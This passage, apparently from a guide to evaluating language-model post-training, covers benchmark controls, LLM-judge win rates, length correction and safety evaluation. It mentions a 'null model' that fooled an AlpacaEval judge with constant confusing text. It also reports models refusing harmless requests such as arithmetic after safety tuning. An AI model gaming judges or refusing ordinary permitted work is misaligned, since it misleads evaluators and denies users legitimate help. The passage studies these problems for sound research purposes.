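$A(M_0)$ is the starting model after SFT on task data, which is also one of the simplest rival methods. The adjusted gain therefore measures what the method adds beyond this SFT. If the method is itself a form of training on the task, the adjusted gain will be close to zero however well the method works.

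Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues produced this result on purpose. They fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data, which raised MMLU scores by 8.6 points and GSM8K scores by 22.3. They then trained both the fine-tuned and the original models on the same data, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. This showed that the remedy removes an advantage due to task training. But the fine-tuned models really could solve 22 more school problems in every hundred, which would matter to a user who needed a model for school arithmetic.

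Training every model equally before testing can also cancel the effects of a developer's whole post-training process. In one of Zhang and colleagues' question-answering rankings, the pretrained Gemma-2-9B came first and its instruction-tuned version seventeenth. After equal training, they came first and second. Qwen2.5-14B moved from second to third, and its instruct version from twenty-fourth to fourth. Zhang and colleagues say the adjusted score measures a model's potential after adaptation, and they recommend testing a model directly to find out whether it is ready to use.

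Equal task training is a good way to test whether a method improves reasoning or knowledge in a way that ordinary practice would not. It is a poor test of whether people will get better answers from the treated model as it stands, and it is unsuitable for testing a change in conduct. For example, a method might teach a model to admit uncertainty, and shared training on 100,000 confident answers might then remove that behaviour, leaving an adjusted gain of zero.

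Changing the question format is a check that takes less compute and doesn't change the model's weights. If a gain on multiple-choice questions disappears when the same questions are asked in cloze form, the method has probably improved test-taking more than knowledge.

### Equal training without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of substitute can affect the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

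Wang and Heckel propose using reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on one labelled example, a question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the most common one among its own attempts. Changing the labelled example altered MATH-500 accuracy by less than 1%. To check that training on test questions was fair, they also trained models on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models weren't merely learning particular questions.

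Wang and Heckel used the procedure to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the scores those teams reported, the fine-tuned models led by an average of 27 points. After the procedure, the lead nearly vanished, and the original model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains come from task familiarity rather than better reasoning.

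The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The scores behind the 27-point gap came from different papers' scripts, so part of the gap may have been measurement error that disappeared when Wang and Heckel tested all the models themselves. The procedure also gives the starting model reinforcement learning on mathematics, which removes much of the difference between it and models that other teams improved the same way. In *Spurious Rewards*, majority-vote rewards alone added 27 points to this same model, which has memorised part of MATH-500. The experiment is more convincing as a control run, because it shows that a simple procedure needing only one labelled example can match several elaborate ones.

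DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept its lead after the procedure. This suggests it had learned something the starting model couldn't quickly learn from its own answers.

The procedure works only when several attempts can give exactly the same answer, such as a number or a diagnosis, so it can't prepare a model for a test of advice or conversation.

### Tests held back until the end

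A team that checks its benchmark scores every week will keep the data and settings that raise them. Some of what it keeps will help only on those benchmarks, as may have happened with UltraMix.

Lambert and colleagues dealt with this in Tülu 3 by dividing their benchmarks into two groups. They used the development evaluations to make decisions about the recipe, and ran the unseen evaluations only once the recipe was final. For each main skill, they chose tests for both groups:

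| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, DROP | AGIEval |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Programming | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following instructions | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |

A disappointing result is easier to interpret when the benchmarks test the same skills. IFEval uses constraints such as a minimum number of words. IFEval-OOD uses new kinds of constraint, and the Tülu 3 models scored much lower on it. The new constraints may simply be harder, so gains on the two benchmarks are more informative than scores. If a method adds 10 points on IFEval and nothing on IFEval-OOD, it has probably taught the model IFEval's particular constraints.

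Calling a test unseen means only that the team hasn't used it to make decisions. The starting model's developer may have used it for years, and the developers of a competing method may have tuned on it. Once the team changes its training recipe in response to the result, the test is no longer unseen. The unseen tests should include at least one outside the training task, since methods in Li's OXRL experiments differed greatly on GSM8K but hardly at all elsewhere.

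### Ceilings and floors

A benchmark is saturated when good models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. If a model scores 95%, a method that corrects a fifth of its errors adds only 1 percentage point. On a 500-question test, that is five questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mistakes in the answer key also lower the highest score a model can earn with correct answers, and beyond that score it can gain points only by matching the mistakes.

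A test can also be too hard to show a gain. *Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) trained a Llama 3 model on 5,000 examples and tested it on Arena-Hard and on MT-Bench, where a judge marks each answer out of 10. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 4.5 after SFT to 5.5 after DPO. Its Arena-Hard score was 0 after SFT and still below 0.5 after DPO, so a team that used only Arena-Hard would have concluded that DPO did nothing.

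MT-Bench was less sensitive than Arena-Hard to improvements in a stronger starting model. When Li and Xu retrained SimPO from Llama 3 8B Instruct, its Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8 to 66.6, but its MT-Bench score rose only from 7.2 to 7.3 with the same judge. Perhaps the judge gave most competent answers similar scores and distinguished between them only when comparing two side by side. A benchmark that worked well in an older paper may therefore not suit a newer model.

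### Win rates against a fixed reference

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the usual method is to show a judge two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a given model's answer. AlpacaEval 2 compares every model with the same reference answers, written by GPT-4 Turbo. This saves work because each new model has only one opponent, but it measures the win rate over GPT-4 Turbo, not over the starting model.

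Two models' win rates against the same reference don't determine how often one would beat the other directly. Llama 3 8B Instruct beat the reference on 25.3% of prompts, and the best SimPO model trained from it did so on 47.5%, with neither rate corrected for length. If every comparison is a simple win or loss and the judge ranks the three answers to each prompt consistently, it must prefer the SimPO model's answer on at least 22.2% of prompts, where that model beat the reference and the starting model lost to it. On the remaining prompts, both models may have beaten the reference or both may have lost to it, and either could have the better answer. The direct win rate of the SimPO model could therefore be anywhere from 22.2% to 100%.

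A method could raise the win rate against a reference while making most answers worse. Suppose the starting model narrowly loses to the reference on all 100 prompts. Training improves 40 of its answers enough to win and makes the other 60 slightly worse. The reference win rate rises from 0% to 40%, but in a direct comparison the judge would prefer the starting model's answers on 60 prompts. Conversely, if the reference is very strong, every answer can improve while the win rate stays at 0%.

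To turn the two rates into a direct one, researchers need a further assumption. The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies DPO and Elo ratings, gives each language model a single strength. If $w_T$ and $w_0$ are the reference win rates of the treated and starting models, it predicts a direct win rate of

$$
\frac{o_T}{o_T+o_0}, \qquad o_T=\frac{w_T}{1-w_T}, \quad o_0=\frac{w_0}{1-w_0}
$$

which is 73% in the SimPO example. Judge models follow this rule only roughly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge rated GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as equal and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too, but it won 72%. The 4-point error is small, but such inconsistencies were greater between models of similar strength, and changing the reference model could change the ranking. A new method and a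 well-tuned rival usually are of similar strength.

The researcher should compare the treated model directly with the starting model and with each main rival. For each prompt, the judge should see the two answers in both orders, because many judges favour an answer for its position. If the verdict changes with the order, the researcher can count the comparison as half a win for each model.

Two models can seem much further apart when compared directly than when each is compared with a reference model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, modified DPO to account for how strongly people preferred one answer to another. Their model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, beat a matching DPO model in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on another of 800. On AlpacaEval, the two models' length-controlled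 win rates over the reference were 21.6% and 16.4%, a gap of about 5 points. From those rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a direct win rate of only 58%. The prompts and judges also differed, so inconsistent judging may not be the reason for the mismatch.

The direct win rate measures how often an answer is better, but not by how much. A method that makes every answer very slightly clearer could score close to 100% with a sensitive judge. Reporting a reference win rate as well gives some idea of the size of the change.

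### Correcting for length

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, and preference optimisation often makes answers longer. The developers of AlpacaEval introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024 to separate the two. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$
P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma\Bigl(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Bigr)
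$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the reference, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer its answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so making an already long answer even longer has little effect on the prediction. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for some models than for others. The developers then set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference's.

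Suppose a model has no real advantage, so $\theta$ is zero, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. If $\phi$ is 0.8 and the prompts are equally hard, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.8 \times 0.76)$, or about 65%, while the length-controlled rate is 50%.

Li and Xu's experiments on Mistral 7B Instruct show how much the correction can matter. They trained one model with UIDPO and another with an older definition of the information pattern that UIDPO rewards.

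| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13.4 | 19.2 | 1,500 |
| UIDPO | 23.2 | 34.3 | 1,550 |
| UIDPO, older definition | 33.3 | 31.3 | 2,895 |

The older definition has a raw win rate 10 points higher than the newer one, but its answers are nearly twice as long. After correction for length, its win rate is 3 points lower.

The regression removes only the part of the judge's preference that varies with length. Headings, bullet points, a confident tone and praise for the user's question can still influence the judge. The correction may also remove real improvements, since an answer sometimes has to be longer to include a missing step. If almost all of a model's answers are much longer than the reference, the regression is fitted on few cases of equal length, so the corrected rate is largely extrapolated.

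Length-controlled AlpacaEval's ranking of models has a 0.98 correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. People usually cite this correlation to defend the benchmark. It was measured across a wide range of models, many of them easy to tell apart, so it is weak evidence about a 4-point difference between two models trained from the same checkpoint.

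Length control also didn't stop deliberate manipulation. In 2024, researchers tested a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. They wrote the text to confuse the judge, and although it contained no useful answer, it got a higher length-controlled win rate than the leading real models of the time. Even when a team isn't trying to cheat, training that rewards whatever a judge-like model prefers can drift towards weaker versions of the same trick, so someone has to read a sample of the winning answers.

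### How often judges are right

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *REIFE*, compared the verdicts of 38 language models with human verdicts on four sets of answer pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the humans 85.7% of the time on average, Llama 3.1 70B 82.9% and Llama 2 7B 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. They also tried the judging prompts from well-known benchmarks against a simple prompt that just asked which answer was better and warned against common biases. These are the results with GPT-4o as the judge:

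| Judging prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MTBench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.5 | 84.5 | 79.8 | 81.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5 | 78.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0 | 70.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The largest differences are on LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer often looks attractive but doesn't do what the user asked. GPT-4o was 14 points less accurate on these pairs with AlpacaEval's prompt than with the simple one. Even with the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 36.4% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attractive answers were systematically misleading it. The benchmark prompts did better than the simple one on MTBench, but human annotators agreed with each other on only 81% of those pairs, which makes differences of a few points hard to interpret.

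These judges date from 2024, and newer ones are probably more accurate. What matters for measuring a gain is whether the mistakes favour one side. Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability $a$ and its mistakes are random. If the treated model's answer is really better on a share $p$ of prompts, the judge will report a win rate of

$$
w = ap + (1-a)(1-p)
$$

With $a$ at 0.81 and $p$ at 0.60, the reported rate $w$ is 56%. Random mistakes therefore make a real gain look smaller, but they can't create one, because $w$ is 50% whenever $p$ is 50%.

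A judge's systematic errors can make a method appear to improve a model when it doesn't. If a judge picks the neater-looking answer on a fifth of prompts regardless of content, and judges the rest correctly, then training that only makes the formatting neater will produce a measured win rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore less informative than its accuracy on pairs where one answer has the style that the training encourages. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of judges changed from one dataset to another, so a judge that did well on general chat may still be weak on the answers a particular method produces.

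### Changing the judge

Judging with GPT-4 Turbo is expensive, and many teams now use something else. Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4o for Arena-Hard, and Khorasani and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for AlpacaEval. Li and Xu had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B judge the same methods on AlpacaEval 2, with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers as the reference. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Model | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B |
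|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (start) | 26.0 | 45.8 |
| SimPO, retrained | 51.9 | 60.8 |
| UIDPO | 49.0 | 63.2 |
| **SimPO's gain** | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| **UIDPO's gain** | 23.0 | 17.4 |

SimPO's gain is more than 10 points smaller with the Llama judge than with GPT-4 Turbo. Scores closer to the top of the scale explain only part of this difference, because training also multiplied the odds of beating the reference by less (1.8 with the Llama judge, 3.1 with GPT-4 Turbo). Li and Xu copied the starting model's score of 26.0 from the SimPO paper, so a difference in the sampled answers may also have contributed.

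The ranking of the two methods also changes with the judge. SimPO leads by 2.9 points under GPT-4 Turbo, but UIDPO leads by 2.4 under the Llama judge. Li and Xu estimate the error at about 2.5 points either way, so neither judge gives good evidence that one method is better, though a paper that used only one of them could still have reported a winner.

The starting model's 20-point rise may partly reflect the judges' bias towards familiar writing. Language models tend to rate their own outputs higher, and GPT-4 Turbo compared every candidate with answers it had written itself. This would not bias Llama 3.3 towards the reference answers, but it may have been biased towards answers from another Llama model. Mistral 7B Instruct provides a rough check. It scored 17.1 with GPT-4 Turbo in the SimPO experiments and 19.2 with Li and Xu's Llama judge, a rise of only about 2 points. If the Llama judge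 simply gave every model higher scores, Mistral's score should have risen more. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, and other differences between them may be responsible.

A win rate is therefore meaningless without the names of the judge, the reference and the judging prompt. If a team changes any of them, it has to run the starting model and the rival methods again. It is sensible to use two judges from different developers, ideally neither from the company that made the starting model. The team should choose both judges before seeing any results and report the results from both. If the judges disagree about which method is better, the fair conclusion is that the test didn't establish which is better.

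### A reward model that resembles the judge

Preference pairs often come from a model's scores rather than people's. For example, GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. Saeidi and colleagues trained on those scores, then used GPT-4 to judge MT-Bench and GPT-4o to judge Arena-Hard. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers with long introductions, the trained model learns to write them and the judge then rewards them, so the benchmark score rises whether or not people find the answers more useful.

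This can be put in a simple model. Let $q$ be the real quality of an answer and $s$ the strength of some irrelevant stylistic feature. If the reward model scores an answer as $q + k_R s$ and the judge scores it as $q + k_J s$, training pushes up the first quantity and the evaluation measures

$$
\text{measured gain} = \Delta q + k_J\,\Delta s
$$

When $k_R$ is large, adding more of the feature may be the easiest way to earn a reward, which would make $\Delta s$ large. A judge that also favors the feature has a large $k_J$ and scores the increase as improvement, while a judge with a $k_J$ of zero measures only the change in quality.

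The reward model and the judge can overlap even when they are different models. The reward model may have been trained on GPT-4's judgments, or built on the same pretrained model as the judge. Li and Xu used training pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and then used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge for most of their tests. In the SimPO experiments, ArmoRM's labels led to higher AlpacaEval 2 scores than PairRM's, but the scores alone can't show whether ArmoRM judged quality better or its preferences were closer to those of GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's judge.

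If the judge shares the preferences behind the training labels, the gain over the starting model is the result most likely to be inflated, because the starting model never trained on those labels. Comparing two methods trained on the same labels is safer because both can benefit from the shared preferences, but a method that follows the labels more closely will still pick up more of the style the judge favors.

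Khorasani and colleagues trained on preferences from human annotators and used the Skywork reward model only as a judge, so their model wasn't trained directly on the judge's scores. Its answers were also shorter on average than DPO's, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain its 68% win rate. They also report higher average rewards for it, but those rewards come from the same Skywork model as the win rate, so they aren't independent evidence.

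To check for overlap between the reward model's preferences and the chosen judge's, a team can score the same pairs of answers with both and with a judge from an unrelated developer. If the treated model wins 75% of the time according to the reward model, 68% according to the chosen judge and 54% according to the unrelated judge, much of the gain probably reflects preferences that the first two share. The best-of-$N$ control with the training reward model also helps detect this overlap.

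### When to use human raters

Human raters are needed when all the available judge models have some connection with the training signal, or when they disagree about the result. They are also needed when the claim is about people, for example that users trust the answers appropriately or find them less patronising. For medical or legal advice, the raters should be experts, since an ordinary reader may be as likely as a judge model to rate a confident mistake highly. If the method is for a language or group of users that the judge model has little information about, it needs raters who speak that language or belong to that group.

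People can also be biased towards longer and more flattering answers, and they often disagree, as the 81% agreement on MTBench shows. The study should hide which model wrote which answer, randomise the order and get more than one verdict on each pair.

A team doesn't need human verdicts on every prompt. It can use the judge model on the full set and have people rate a random sample of the pairs, half from those where the judge preferred the treated model and half from those where it preferred the starting model. Let $w$ be the judge's win rate for the treated model. Let $a$ be the share of the first half in which people also preferred the treated model, and $b$ the share of the second half in which people preferred the treated model although the judge didn't. The estimated human win rate is

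$$
w_{\text{human}} = wa + (1-w)b
$$

Suppose the judge's win rate for the treated model is 68%, and the sample gives an $a$ of 0.75 and a $b$ of 0.35. The corrected estimate is 0.68 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.35, or about 62%, so the correction removes about a third of the judge's 18-point margin over an even split. With 100 pairs in each half, $a$ and $b$ are uncertain by several points, and the confidence interval for the estimate has to include that uncertainty. The correction also holds only for the models in the sample. Each treated model needs its own human sample, because a new method may produce a style on which the judge makes different mistakes.

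## Testing safety training and counting its costs

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on most safety benchmarks, because these benchmarks count only how often a model complies with harmful requests. Tests of conduct can have the same weakness. A method that teaches a model to admit uncertainty will look successful even if the model expresses doubt about everything it writes. So when a method targets safety or conduct, researchers have to measure its drawbacks as carefully as its benefits.

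### Little headroom on easy tests

Most released instruction-tuned models already refuse plainly worded harmful requests. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a safety method on three such models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with only three of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench (0.58%), so no method could reduce that count by more than three. The same model complied about 61% of the time on WildJailbreak and Fortress, which disguise harmful requests, so these harder tests leave room for a sizeable improvement.

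Some researchers leave more room for improvement by starting from a model whose refusals have been removed. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. After standard DPO, these models gave harmful responses to 23.5% of test requests on average, compared with 9.9% after a new variant of DPO. When they repeated the experiment on the developers' normal releases, the average fell only from 2.1% to 1.3%. The largest change was for Llama on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, where harmful responses fell from 30 to 17 out of 450 requests.

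The 13.6-point gain is therefore evidence about teaching refusal almost from scratch. Someone starting from a normal release should expect a gain closer to the other result, which was less than a point and came from single runs. Both gains are over standard DPO, not over the starting model.

Testing in other languages can reveal room for improvement that English tests miss. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that Olmo 3 7B Instruct complied with 1.3% of harmful requests in English but with 21.5% on average across 60 languages. Newer models may have little room to improve even in other languages, as Qwen3.5-27B complied with only 0.4% of the translated requests.

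### Four things to measure

| Measure | Possible tests | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | WildJailbreak, Fortress, HarmBench | Whether the model has become safer |
| Refusal of harmless requests | XSTest, OR-Bench, ordinary questions | Whether it simply refuses more |
| General ability | MMLU, GSM8K, tests of the intended field | Whether training damaged knowledge or reasoning |
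| Behaviour on request types absent from training | Held-out kinds of harm, held-out languages | Whether the lesson extends beyond the training examples |

Researchers should take all four measurements on the starting model, the treated model, the main rival, and the starting model with a safety instruction in its system prompt.

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The test should also include ordinary questions, because over-refusal can spread to them. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B on refusals of harmful requests, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Average compliance on three benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 83% to below 1%. But the model also refused 95.75% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, up from none, and 99% of a set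 of database questions.

Xue and colleagues think this happens because harmful requests also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me", and the model learns to refuse that wording too. In support of this, the fine-tuned model refused 71% of harmless rewrites of its training requests, but only 45% of rewrites that were less similar to the originals. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones, refusals of arithmetic fell to 1%, and the model complied with 4% of harmful requests. A good over-refusal test should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the training data. It should also detect refusals more reliably than the method used here, which looks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and can miss refusals worded differently.

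A simple calculation shows what indiscriminate refusal would look like. Let $h_0$ and $h_T$ be the starting and treated models' rates of compliance with harmful requests, and $b_0$ the starting model's rate of compliance with harmless ones. If training only made the model refuse a random share of everything, its compliance with harmless requests would be

$$
b_{\text{blind}} = b_0\,\frac{h_T}{h_0}
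$$

A method has taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones only if the treated model complies with harmless requests at a rate above this figure.

### PolicyAlign on three instruction-tuned models

PolicyAlign trains a model from a written safety policy, without example answers. A strong language model writes requests that would violate the policy, and a filter keeps those where the policy changes the model's response most. The model is then trained with on-policy self-distillation. The teacher's prompt contains the policy instead of a worked solution, so the student learns to respond as if the policy were in its own prompt.

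The table gives average compliance over four harmful benchmarks, full compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts, and average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH-500.

| Model | Version | Harmful compliance | Harmless compliance | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Start | 19.3 | 92.0 | 24.7 |
| | Start, policy in prompt | 8.2 | 68.8 | 25.1 |
| | SFT | 5.6 | 73.2 | 21.3 |
| | PolicyAlign | 4.7 | 90.0 | 24.8 |
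| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Start | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| | Start, policy in prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| | SFT | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| | PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Start | 23.9 | 96.4 | 51.8 |
| | Start, policy in prompt | 7.5 | 82.4 | 50.3 |
| | SFT | 3.7 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| | PolicyAlign | 3.0 | 90.4 | 52.1 |

Plain SFT on safe answers made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct much safer, but its compliance with harmless prompts fell from 94.4% to 81.6%, or 32 fewer of the 250 prompts. Its MATH-500 score also fell by 13 points. Random refusal would have left harmless compliance at about 24%, so the SFT model had learned a good deal about which requests to refuse.

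PolicyAlign also doubled the number of harmless prompts that didn't get full compliance from the same model, from 14 to 28. Its advantage over other trained models is more that it reduces harmless compliance less than that it is safer. GRPO with a reward based on the policy reached 7.5% harmful compliance, only half a point worse than PolicyAlign, but its harmless compliance was 82.0%.

When Wu and colleagues picked training requests at random instead of using the filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harmful compliance was 26% on WildJailbreak and 28% on Fortress after PolicyAlign, compared with 14% and 18% after SFT. PolicyAlign's safety lead over SFT therefore depends on the choice of requests, and a fair comparison has to train both methods on the same ones.

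Ability tests should match the intended use. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on a medical safety policy lowered its score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, from 58.9% to 57.3% with PolicyAlign and to 46.0% with SFT. A hospital choosing between the methods would care more about these scores than about scores on competition mathematics.

### A curriculum and its effect on MMLU

The DPO variant that Kumar and colleagues tested is a curriculum, which presents preference pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's own answer is already closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training has three stages, and the model from each stage becomes the DPO reference for the next. These are averages over three training seeds, starting from the models without refusals:

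| Model | Harmful responses: DPO | Curriculum | MMLU: DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.2 | 13.9 | 59.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1 | 13.3 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3 | 2.6 | 62.9 | 59.9 |

Every model was safer after the curriculum than after standard DPO, but scored 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU. Kumar and colleagues describe general capabilities as preserved, which is too favorable for Yi, because its loss is several times the variation between seeds. The safety training may have reduced capabilities further than these scores show, because they compare the curriculum only with standard DPO and not with the starting models. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% for both methods, but the models started with their refusals removed, which may make them less prone to over-refusal than a normal release.

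The extra safety and the lower MMLU scores could have the same cause. Replacing the reference model after each stage lets the treated model move further from its starting point, as a smaller $\beta$ would in ordinary DPO. All the methods used a $\beta$ of 0.1. A useful control would lower $\beta$ in standard DPO until its drop in MMLU score matched the curriculum's, then compare harmful responses. But the extra movement probably isn't the whole explanation, because a version that gradually introduced harder pairs while keeping the original reference model achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point improvement.

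Every kind of harm in the evaluation appeared in the training data, but several were rare. For the kinds that each made up less than 5% of the data, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5% with the curriculum. For the common kinds, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the curriculum worked about equally well on rare and common kinds, although the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare ones.

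The safety data also needs checking when DPO is the comparison method. In the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the safer of two, and Kumar and colleagues found that 82% of preferred answers were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, where "rejected" often meant less helpful, 87% of rejected answers were safe. They kept only 12% of the pairs from the two datasets. GPT-4o-mini both filtered the pairs and judged the final responses, so every method had some advantage from matching its preferences.

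### Tracking costs through each training stage

Neuwinger and colleagues built pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share most of their wording, in up to 60 languages. They trained instruction-tuned models with SFT on refusals, harmless answers and general instruction data, then with DPO, and tested them after each stage. Each result comes from a single training seed.

| Model | Stage | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmless pairs | OR-Bench refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
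|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Start | 10.3 | 10.3 | 82.6 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| | SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Start | 21.5 | 2.7 | 52.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| | SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Start | 15.9 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| | SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 35.7 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
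| | SFT, then DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 24.8 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

SFT produced most of the safety gain, and DPO then removed much of the over-refusal on the matched pairs. A study that stopped after SFT would have overestimated how much over-refusal the safety training causes.

The two over-refusal tests can give opposite results. After SFT, Olmo refused half as many OR-Bench prompts but ten times as many of the harmless prompts in the matched pairs. Neither test has reliable labels, so zero refusals is the wrong target on either. A judge model labeled about 20% of OR-Bench prompts harmful, and human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in the matched pairs. Much of the increase on the matched pairs came from partial or hedged answers, which bother users less than outright refusals.

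All three models lost mathematical ability, but the safety examples may not be the cause. General instruction data made up almost three-quarters of the SFT mixture. When Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same SFT to Olmo's earlier SFT checkpoint, the GSM8K score fell by 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 points for the finished release. Both models ended at about 76%. The added SFT seems to have undone much of the gain from the developer's later training stages.

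A run on a pretrained model supports this explanation. The full mixture lowered the pretrained Apertus v1.5's GSM8K score from 67.6% to 58.0%, while the safety data alone lowered it only to 66.8%. But the older Apertus model lost about 5 points with either mixture. Training each instruction-tuned model on the general data alone would show how much of its loss came from the safety data.

The safety training covered 44 languages, leaving 16 to test whether its effects transferred. Llama's average harmful compliance fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the non-English training languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the held-out languages, so the reduction transferred almost fully. However, Olmo's harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, one of the training languages. Perhaps the starting model wrote Amharic too poorly to give a harmful answer, and training improved its Amharic.

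### Safety scores that follow capability

More often, greater capability raises a safety score. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, their name for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They scored dozens of models on standard capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to give each model one capability score, the weighted combination of its benchmark results that best captures the differences between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score.

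Scores on some safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Scores on other tests, such as those for social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not rise with capability in the same way. Ren and colleagues recommended checking how closely a benchmark's scores correlate with capability before using it to claim progress in safety.

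A correlation between capability and benchmark scores across models doesn't show what caused the higher scores, since the developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. A benchmark that follows capability can still measure something valuable, because people benefit when a model makes fewer false claims, whatever the reason. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, because random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either. Even with these limits, it is risky to credit a safety method with an improvement that a more capable model would have shown anyway.

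Using the same starting model for every method removes most of this problem, because the models being compared have the same size and pretraining. The method itself could still make the model more capable, so the researcher should estimate how much of the safety gain that would explain. If $\Delta S$ is the safety gain, $\Delta C$ the change in capability, and $k$ the usual increase in the safety score per point of capability, the remainder is

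$$
\Delta S - k\,\Delta C
$$

Comparing two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, neither trained with PolicyAlign, gives a rough value for $k$. In the PolicyAlign study, the 14-billion-parameter model scores 8.0 points higher on the ability tests than the 7-billion-parameter model, and its harmful compliance is 7.6 points lower, so $k$ is about 7.6/8.0, or 0.95. PolicyAlign raised the smaller model's ability by 0.8 points, which would account for less than 1 point of its 24.6-point safety gain.

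### Reporting a gain with no agreed exchange rate

There is no agreed way to weigh harmful answers against unnecessary refusals, but a composite score implicitly sets a weighting. Xue and colleagues combined average harmful compliance and average refusal of harmless requests into one number, where lower is better. Two models with opposite behavior got nearly the same score. The uncensored Llama model scored 89.95 because it complied with most harmful requests, and after SFT with ordinary instructions it scored 90.04 because it refused almost everything. Xue and colleagues define the number as a mean, but these figures are sums, and a second table gives 70.72 for the uncensored model with the same component rates.

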